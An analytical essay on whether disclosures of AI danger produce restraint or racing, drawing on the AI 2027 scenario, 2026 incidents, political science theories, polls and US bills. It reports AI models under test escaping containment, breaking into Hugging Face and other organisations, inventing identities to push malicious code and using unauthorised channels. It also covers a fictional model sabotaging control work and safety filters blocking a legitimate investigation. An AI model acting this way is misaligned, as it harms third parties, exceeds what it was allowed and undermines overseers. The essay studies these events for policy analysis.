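# Does public disclosure of AI danger lead to restraint or to faster racing?

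## What is disclosed, who reacts, and why the effect is disputed

Frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models, know much more than outsiders about how those models fail. Some of that knowledge becomes public when an employee leaks a document to a newspaper, a government testing body publishes a report, or the developer announces that something has gone wrong. People disagree about what follows. Disclosure may slow development by alarming voters and regulators and pushing the developer to take more care. Or it may speed development up, because news that an AI system is dangerous is very often also news that it is powerful, and competitors who hear that tend to want one of their own.

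*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, shows how a single leak could lead to either restraint or racing. Researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging the work meant to keep AI under human control, and they present the evidence in an internal memo. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits demanding a pause. The White House sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese competitor, is only two months behind. The scenario has two endings, which follow the same leak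 and outcry but diverge on two committee votes. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of the public pressure. In the other, it votes 6–4 to carry on, and humans eventually lose control of their future.

### Terms

Here, a disclosure is any release to outsiders of information about an AI system's danger, whether by a leak, an official report or the developer's own publication. A leak is a disclosure made without the permission of the organisation that holds the information, whatever the motive, so both an accidental release and a whistleblower's memo count as leaks.

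Danger information in a disclosure concerns harm, failure or loss of control, while capability information concerns how capable a system is, how far ahead its developer is, or how the developer built it.

Restraint means slower, smaller or more heavily checked AI development than would have happened without the disclosure. Racing means that a developer or government speeds up development or does less safety work because it thinks a rival is close or ahead. A company is racing if it drops a round of safety tests for fear of a competitor, even if its pace stays the same, but not if it speeds up because its customers are impatient.

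In practice, information about an AI's danger is hard to separate from information about its capability. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had to admit, more or less, that its models had broken into real systems unaided. During an internal test of their hacking ability, they had got out of an isolated environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure revealed a danger, since the containment had failed and the models had attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. It also revealed that OpenAI has models able to complete a long, complicated intrusion without a human operator. One of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI described as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time. OpenAI said it was publishing partly to help defenders and partly “to help calibrate on what models are now capable of”.

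Clément Delangue co-founded Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. He wrote that his company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, and that it was “quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously” (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*).

Disclosing that a model is dangerous because of what it can do necessarily advertises the model. Rivals learn much less from a disclosure that someone set up a test carelessly. The disclosures of 2026 include both kinds.

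### The disclosures of March to August 2026

The first disclosure was an accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. Two outside security researchers found and reviewed the material. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, blamed “human error” and closed the store, so the leak is well established. The draft described the model as “currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities” and gave this as a reason for caution. Rivals could also read it as a clear statement that Anthropic was ahead.

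Five days later, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The code contained practical information about capabilities, showing how Anthropic had built a product, and came with no warning about danger. The leak falls outside the definition of a disclosure, but competitors could still learn from it.

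Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure and that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI identified the model five days later. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with its testing contractor, Irregular. The techniques were basic, so Anthropic's disclosure revealed fairly little about the models' capabilities.

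The next disclosure came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times on seven models between 25 and 28 July, and in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real targets on the live internet, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Alongside AISI's report, OpenAI admitted that GPT-5.6 Sol had also exploited a real website in a test involving Irregular, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The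 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account of the July events.

| Date (2026) | What came out | Who revealed it | Willingly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Draft post on Claude Mythos and its cybersecurity risks | Nolan, from files Anthropic had left open | No. Anthropic confirmed it afterwards |
| 16 July | An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | Yes |
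| 21 July | The agent ran on OpenAI models under test | OpenAI | Yes, once the victim had gone public |
| 30 July | Claude models had entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic | Yes |
| 4 August | Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs | AISI, as Business Standard reported | Yes, by the tester; the models' developers published their own accounts |
| Early August | GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a real website in a separate test | OpenAI, as Mint reported | Yes, alongside AISI's report |
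| 26 August | The models had also communicated through unauthorised channels | OpenAI | Yes |

Some disclosures are more voluntary than others. OpenAI's security team had noticed the odd activity itself, but Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the break-in, and nobody outside OpenAI can know whether it would have published otherwise. Anthropic could have stayed quiet much more easily because, of the three organisations, the two it had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

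### Who hears, and what they can do

A disclosure can change the course of AI development only if it tells people something they didn't already know. Those people must also have some power over development and choose to use it, and their actions must change how fast or how carefully someone builds the next model.

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have already sent home the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 by the time the leaked memo reaches the newspaper. The American public learns a great deal from the leak, but China learns rather little about what OpenBrain can build. Other things equal, a leak like that should produce more restraint than racing, since the people most likely to race already had the capability information.

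The public, the group furthest from AI development, can vote, protest or stop buying AI products, but its interest may not last. Legislators mostly get their information from the same newspapers as the public, but they can summon witnesses and eventually pass laws. News that a company's model has broken into another firm gives investors a reason to sell its shares, because the company may face lawsuits and delays, and a reason to buy them, because it may own the best model in the world.

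Other developers react fastest, because they learn both about a failure they may share and about where a competitor stands. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission and, by its own account, in response to it. It went through 141,006 test runs, found the three break-ins and stopped all its hacking evaluations. Nolan (2026) called OpenAI Anthropic's “bitter rival in the AI race”, and Anthropic's statement shows some signs of that rivalry. It commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed the ways in which Anthropic's own incidents were milder, including that its newest model had stopped when it identified the target as real.

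Foreign governments can fund national projects, propose talks or tighten their own rules. Britain responded in August by defending testing. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that finding and sharing such behaviour was exactly what AISI existed to do. A government that saw itself as competing for the lead might have drawn a different conclusion from the same report.

The home government's security agencies may know more than the press before any disclosure, and they have the strongest powers, from export controls to taking over a project. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from public access after the US government imposed export controls, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026).

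The same article describes a danger disclosure that was used to argue for fewer checks. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, the work was blocked by their safety filters, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's council of science advisers, concluded that safety restrictions were putting American models at a competitive disadvantage. Hugging Face had explicitly written that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. The article that carried Sacks's comment still listed the attacking model as unknown. It turned out to be an American model running with some of its restrictions loosened for the test.

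### The problem of comparison

Suppose that AI development is moving faster three months after a disclosure than it was before. It's tempting to say that the disclosure caused racing. But restraint and racing are both about what would have happened otherwise, and nobody gets to observe that. If S₁ is the speed of development after the disclosure, S₀ the speed it would have reached without one, and B the speed beforehand, then:

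S₁ − B = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − B)

Anyone can roughly measure how the pace of AI development changes after a disclosure, but that change combines the effect of the disclosure with the change that was coming anyway. Suppose development was going to speed up by 10% regardless, and it speeds up by only 6% after the disclosure. The record would show acceleration, even though the disclosure made development slower than it would have been.

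AI development was already accelerating before the Mythos leak in March 2026. In February, OpenAI released the first model that it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the same week. By March, Anthropic had finished training a model that it described as dramatically better than Opus 4.6 on several kinds of test. A further acceleration in the summer could therefore be explained without any disclosure.

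Disclosure can also be wrongly credited with restraint. Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos, as Metz noted in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, but it had planned to do so before the public heard of the model. The leaked draft already described a cautious rollout, beginning with a small group of early users. It also included a publication date, so the leak changed, at most, when people found out and in whose words.

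Calls for a slowdown have the same problem. On 9 July, a week before Hugging Face published anything, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a new essay from the *AI 2027* group that urged the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". A count of such proposals after the July disclosures would have to exclude those already in circulation. Laws are harder still to attribute to a disclosure, since a bill that passes in the autumn may have been mostly written in the spring. Measuring the effect on legislation means comparing drafts from before and after the disclosure and checking whether a stalled bill started moving.

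An incident and its disclosure also have separate effects. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was tightening controls on its infrastructure “at the cost of research velocity” while it patched the vulnerabilities. That is restraint, but a company that finds a vulnerability in its own test environment would presumably fix it whether or not it told anybody. Disclosure accounts only for the extra care OpenAI took because others would know, and its statement gives no way to measure that.

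Disclosures and racing could also rise together because they share a cause, even if neither influences the other. A jump in ability makes a model more likely to do something alarming in a test, and it gives competitors a reason to hurry. The summer's disclosures also came so close together, with four in the 20 days from 16 July to 4 August, that nobody could attribute a later change to any one of them.

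People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about the effect, because they make different assumptions about S₀. If developers are already going as fast as their chips allow, a disclosure cannot speed them up much, and nearly all of its possible influence is towards restraint. DeepCent is in roughly this position in *AI 2027*. It moves at half of OpenBrain's pace mainly because it lacks computing power, and more fear would not by itself give it more chips. But a frightened government can buy or seize more chips, and a developer can go faster with the chips it has by dropping safety work. This second route seems more worrying, because it is quick and hard to see from outside.

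Anthropic's July review is the best-documented effect of disclosure in the 2026 record, because the company named the cause and the dates fit. Anthropic says it began the review because it learned that the models behind the attack belonged to OpenAI. Hugging Face had described the same attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and Anthropic doesn't mention that announcement as a reason. Yet on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's admission, AISI began an exercise in which it deliberately connected its agents to the live internet.

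## How a revelation gains public attention and loses it

Anthropic acted on OpenAI's admission within two days, but the public and its representatives are slower. People must notice the news, rank it above their other worries, and keep it there until someone drafts a law. Political scientists have studied this process for over fifty years, mostly through riots, oil spills and natural disasters, and their work gives some reason to doubt that alarming news alone produces restraint.

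### Downs, Kingdon and Birkland

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs divided the usual course of public concern, which he named the issue-attention cycle, into five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a bad state of affairs exists and specialists may already be alarmed, but the public takes no notice. A dramatic event then leads to alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, the belief that society can solve the problem fairly soon if it tries. In the third stage, people begin to see what a solution would require, including sacrifices by large groups who profit from whatever causes the problem. Interest then declines as some people lose hope, others find the subject too upsetting or get bored, and a newer issue reaches the stage of alarmed discovery. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes set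 up during the enthusiasm usually survive, and Downs thought such issues keep a higher average level of attention than issues the public has never discovered.

Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, that arise from arrangements benefiting most people or a powerful few, and that aren't exciting enough to hold an audience for long. The AI disclosures fit the first two conditions quite well. The break-ins of July 2026 hurt a handful of companies, while a majority of American adults use chatbots, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. The third is doubtful, because developers keep releasing more capable models and each one can do something newsworthy.

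*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, examines when attention turns into policy, drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. It concludes that three streams run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see something as a problem because of statistics, a crisis or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals for years and drop the ones that are unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to politicians. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised groups, and elections. Now and then a crisis or a change of government opens a policy window, a short period in which advocates can attach a proposal they already have to a problem that officials now care about.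 The window closes when the event drops out of the news, when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or when nobody has a proposal ready.

In Kingdon's account, a disclosure directly affects only the problem stream. It may frighten a senator, but it doesn't supply a bill for the senator to support. Kingdon also found that a disaster rarely pushes an issue to the top of the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm what people already suspected or be followed by similar disasters, because officials can dismiss a single accident as a fluke.

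Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn about at virtually the same time. Officials and industry therefore have no chance to settle on a story first. Birkland found that Congress responded very differently to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers who had worked on the problem for years went to Congress with ideas for reducing the damage next time. No comparable group of experts worked on hurricanes, so Congress mostly talked about relief money. Environmental groups were ready to make use of oil spills, which also put oily birds on television and gave people a company to blame. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a deadlock over oil pollution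 law that had lasted more than a decade.

AI disclosures often fail Birkland's test of simultaneity. Anthropic knew about its three break-ins before anyone else, and it chose when to publish and how to describe them. An oil company can't control the news of a grounded tanker that way. The Hugging Face case was closer to an oil spill, because the victim disclosed it first.

### Eight conditions for a warning shot

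People who work on AI policy use the term warning shot for an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people that a worse one is possible. In 2026 a group of writers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development set out eight conditions that such an event would have to meet before society responded effectively:

1. Likely: the event can plausibly happen.
2. Timely: it happens while people can still prevent something worse.
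3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
4. Sudden: the effects arrive quickly enough for people to experience a single moment, instead of a gradual change that they get used to.
5. Unexpected: it contradicts what people believed, and by enough that they don't dismiss it as bad luck.
6. Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. Producing backlash: people turn against further AI development instead of wanting more of it.
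8. Response available: well-placed advocates already have a credible policy to offer.

The last condition is roughly Kingdon's policy stream. The grading omits this condition because it depends on the advocates and hardly at all on the event.

They then graded the most often discussed warning shots, and were pessimistic about them. A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would probably not be attributed to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus need not contain any sign that its designer used a chatbot. The AI company's records might settle the question, if the company had kept them and was willing to hand them over. Backlash against AI would also be weak, since doctors would be using AI to fight the disease and developers could call the pandemic a reason to go faster.

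Military uses of AI attract less public attention because armies adopt AI gradually and often in secret, so there is no single moment of shock. Footage of armed robots confronting civilians would be shocking, but people might well blame the police force or the robot's manufacturer rather than AI itself. A government that saw what AI did for a rival's army would presumably want the same for its own, and this is the reaction that points most directly towards racing.

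A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to attribute, and it could be visceral if it stopped something people use every day. In 2021, criminals broke into the Colonial Pipeline company's billing systems. They did no physical damage, but the company suspended its pipeline and drivers queued for petrol. In 2015, attackers cut off electricity for about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but hardly anyone outside the security profession remembers it. The writers doubted that another cyberattack would surprise people, and expected much of the anger to turn into demand for AI that defends computer systems. They concluded that a warning shot that leads to an adequate response may quite plausibly never come.

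This conclusion suits people who want action now, and they would consider a response adequate only if it prevented human extinction. A disclosure that made developers somewhat slower and more careful would not meet that standard, but it would still count as restraint.

The paper does not grade the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and it leaves AI systems that escape human control for later work. The grades that follow are therefore not from the paper, though they use its marks of pass, uncertain and fail.

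The break-in passes on likelihood, since it happened. It probably passes on timeliness too, because OpenAI could still change how it tested its models, though anyone who expects uncontrollable systems within a year or two would be less sure. It fails on viscerality because nobody got hurt, no service that ordinary people depend on stopped, and few people outside the software industry had heard of the victim.

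It is unclear whether the event was sudden, because the public got the story in three instalments over about six weeks. Whether it was unexpected depends on the audience. Hugging Face's co-founder was astonished, but CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that roughly 62% of American voters in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll already thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. An event that confirms what most people fear gives them little reason to reconsider their views.

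The incident easily passes the test of attribution, and does much better than a pandemic would, because the victim and the developer both blamed AI. The backlash is uncertain, because some people drew the opposite lesson, as Sacks did when he complained about the safety restrictions on American models. It is also uncertain whether a response is available. The *AI 2027* group had proposed its verified slowdown a week earlier, but that needs an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which would be hard to arrange before people lose interest.

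With three passes, four uncertain grades and one fail, the incident ought to produce a modest public response, if any.

### Opinion before and after July 2026

The best check is a pair of Reuters/Ipsos polls that asked the same question before and after the disclosures. In the later poll, which ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of voters agreed when asked about AI getting out of control, about the same share as 14 months earlier. The polls seem sensitive enough to detect a change in opinion, because the share who said that the government should not let AI choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57%, as CNA reported. Worry about losing control could have dipped between the polls and recovered after July, but this seems unlikely because other polls from the period suggest that unease about AI was growing.

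Questions about speed give a similar result. In February, 63% of American adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too quickly" in a poll of 9 to 11 May. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64%, with 27% saying "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

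The February and October figures look almost identical, but the polls used different questions. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody in that poll was recorded as unsure. If Pew's unsure respondents had been forced to choose, its figure could have been anywhere from 63% to 79%. AP-NORC's 64% is near the bottom of that range, so if anything the comparison suggests a small fall.

The gap between the parties seems to have widened. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP-NORC's figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. Differences in wording should affect both parties similarly, so they probably can't explain all of the change. Between the two polls, President Trump repeatedly argued against a slowdown, saying China would gain from it. Republican voters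 may have heard about the danger and Trump's response to it in the same news reports.

Long-run drift explains most of the remaining movement in public opinion. A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 March found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described this as an 11% increase since the previous April. The Mythos leak was only four days old, so it can have contributed very little to the rise. Worry about jobs also plays a part. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. People with this worry will probably tell pollsters that AI is going too fast, regardless of what happens at Hugging Face.

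News reports can easily present a gradual shift in public opinion as a reaction to the latest incident. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The poll's margin of error was three points. If the August sample was of similar size, the margin for the change between the two polls is about four points, so the rise could be chance.

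In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos from 9 to 13 October, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That was 18 points higher than in the Reuters poll three weeks earlier, but much of the gap probably arose because more people took a side. In the ABC poll 42% called AI good for society, so nearly everybody gave an opinion, whereas half of the people in the Reuters poll were unsure or didn't answer.

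Poll questions about extinction vary just as much. In a poll that ended on 3 June, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the ABC poll, 33% of all adults saw a high risk of it. The difference might reflect a real change over the summer, but the polls also differed in wording and in whom they sampled. At the start of October, almost three in four Americans feared that AI could threaten human survival (International Business Times, 2026, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*). The word "could" presumably accounts for much of that higher figure. Hacking worried people far more than extinction did, with 73% in the ABC poll seeing a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems. The disclosures may well have contributed to that figure, but there is no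 earlier one to compare it with.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported, as the main finding of its September poll, that people mostly want AI development to slow down but not stop. In the September Reuters poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad. For 73%, safe and responsible development mattered more than keeping a lead over other countries, while 23% put the lead first. Taken at face value, that is a large majority for restraint over racing.

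People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, however, and Downs's third stage begins when they learn what they would have to give up. Half of the Americans in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally, even though most thought it bad for society. They might feel differently about a slowdown that took away a product they use. Americans also seem to have reached the alarm Downs described without the "euphoric enthusiasm", the belief that somebody will fix the problem. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, as the University of Georgia noted.

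### How many people put AI first

A worry affects politics more when people rank it above other worries. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In 2025, *AI 2027* forecast that only 4% would name AI in 2027, even with advanced hacking AIs in existence. It reasoned that the most frightening abilities would stay secret, and that the Gallup figure is hard to move even for problems that worry many people, such as climate change, which only 1% had recently named. Some readers thought the forecast was too low, including the host of the YouTube channel *AI Explained*, who argued that it underestimated how angry the public would be about AIs that hack on their own.

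Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate row for AI. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, was at less than half a percent from May to July 2026 and at 1% in August and September. The rise fits the timing of the disclosures. Gallup finished its July interviews on July 19 (Gallup, 2026), two days before OpenAI's admission, so August was the first full month in which people could react to it. But 1% of a typical Gallup sample is about ten people, and with rounding the true rise could be tiny. Gallup may also count some people worried about AI under unemployment.

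So far the forecast looks sound, and perhaps a little high. One of the two reasons for it has failed, because autonomous hacking by AI did not stay secret. The other has held up well, since a well-publicised case of what was supposed to enrage people has moved the share by a point at most. In the scenario, the leaked memo pushes the share to a fifth. Nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that a disclosure can do that without much more visible harm.

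In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Some of this 25% may not really believe their answer, while others may believe it but see nothing that they or their representatives could do about it.

### Whether small incidents numb people or prepare them

*Will there be warning shots?* argues that a series of minor incidents could teach people to ignore the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the essay in August 2025 for the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then, AI models had already cheated on tests and tried to blackmail their operators in laboratory experiments, and the essay describes the reaction as a collective shrug. Yudkowsky and Soares expected each slightly more competent escape attempt to attract less notice, until one succeeded.

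They also doubted that a much bigger shock would help. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts wanted tighter rules on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or more deadly. The pandemic killed millions, and scientists still debate whether it began with a laboratory leak, but gain-of-function research continued largely unhindered.

The events of 2026 support half of this argument. The July break-in received worldwide coverage, contrary to the claim that a more determined escape would not be news. But the polls barely moved, roughly as the argument would imply.

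Small incidents might instead make later action easier. Advocates repeat an idea for years until officials find it familiar, which Kingdon called softening up, and each incident gives them another occasion to repeat it. The essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of members of the US government who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. It suggests that an accident with a fairly simple AI could similarly lead to a ban on far more capable systems, provided that people in government had prepared for it.

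The two arguments mostly concern different groups. The general public may well get used to AI break-ins, while a few hundred researchers, officials and campaigners use each one to improve their proposals. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes suggests the smaller group matters more. Public support for restraint may also not need to grow much, since 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the October Reuters poll already wanted stricter regulation of AI.

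## From public alarm to law

Most Americans wanted stricter regulation of AI in the autumn of 2026, but by early December Congress had passed no law on frontier developers. Opposition from President Trump and the House leadership explains much of this. But most bills fail even when the president doesn't object, and a disclosure helps a bill much more at some stages than at others.

### The stages of a bill

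The process often starts with a hearing, where legislators question witnesses in public. This makes headlines but creates no obligations. A member then introduces a bill, which goes to one or more committees according to its subject. The committee can ignore the bill, as happens to most, or hold a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. The whole chamber votes next, if its leaders allow it, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past the minority's objections. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber overrule him. Even then, not much may change until an agency has written detailed rules and hired people to enforce them.

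Political scientists use the term "veto points" for the stages at which someone can stop a bill. If there are six (hearing, draft, committee, vote, signature and enforcement) and a bill has a 70% chance of surviving each, it has about a 12% chance of surviving them all. A disclosure that raises the first two chances to 95% and leaves the other four unchanged increases the overall chance to only about 22%. These numbers are an illustration, because real stages aren't independent, but the AI bills of 2026 followed a similar pattern.

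On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, pay for independent audits and report serious incidents. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. The bill would give officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, so even if it had become law the day it was introduced, they would have had until 19 January 2027.

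### The September stall

Congress returned from its summer recess on 14 September. The week before, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive had also called for slower development. The House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). A group of House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to postpone the campaign recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, as CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

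Johnson responded to the warnings with the argument for racing. He said companies could slow down voluntarily, but a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Trump called the issue a "hoax". In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not published it, and his deputy did not expect a vote on any AI proposal soon. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

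Republicans were divided on this. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Thom Tillis objected to the word "hoax", though he thought industry should write the first rules. Some Democrats wanted a ban on superintelligent AI, while others wanted only more testing and reporting.

In Kingdon's account, a window closes if nobody has a proposal ready. In September there were plenty of proposals, but none had enough support. The FRONTIER Act would put the Commerce Department in charge, a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would choose the Energy Department, and the AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give Homeland Security part of the job. Each department answers to different congressional committees, so choosing a bill also means choosing which committees will control the subject.

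This rivalry continued after the election. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, had left open the possibility of a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Its more than two dozen members plan to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus can help write bills, but it can't mark them up or send them to the floor.

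### Overriding state law

Preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject, has probably caused more trouble for AI bills than any other provision. AI companies and the Trump administration want one national rulebook. Many state legislators and safety groups, and some conservatives, want states to keep their powers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

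In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

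Fiefia had already lost a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a Utah House committee with no votes against. In February the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). So opposition from Washington can also defeat a state bill, even without a federal law on the subject.

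The FRONTIER Act's clause on state laws is narrower than the June draft's. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, but states could still regulate how people use AI. According to Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

A federal act passed because of a disclosure could leave AI development less restricted if it were weaker than the state laws it displaced or stopped states from adopting stricter ones, so a new law does not necessarily mean more restraint.

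After the midterms, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. This should please critics of the June draft, but it would deny industry the uniform rulebook it wanted in exchange for accepting regulation. Lau and colleagues noted that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

### Which laws the disclosures can explain

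The FRONTIER Act was introduced two days after OpenAI's admission, so it looks like a response. One of the bill's sponsors, the Republican Erin Houchin, encouraged that reading. In the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, she said that "just this week" an advanced AI had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

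But the bill grew out of the June draft, so it should be compared with that text. The biggest addition is a power to halt AI development. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, under a provisional order for 45 days or a final one for 90. The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Rep. Lori Trahan's office issued for the June draft includes no similar power.

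OpenAI's disclosure probably didn't lead to the halting power. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, the morning after the disclosure, and the summary describing the power has a file name dated 21 July. Lawyers are unlikely to have designed a power with its own deadlines, hearings and route of appeal overnight. They might have done it in the five days after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, but criticism of the June draft seems a better explanation. A safety group complained as soon as that draft appeared that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and one of the sponsors thanked researchers and advocates for improving it.

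The June draft also included whistleblower protections, which don't appear in the summary of the July bill. Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill has not had a markup.

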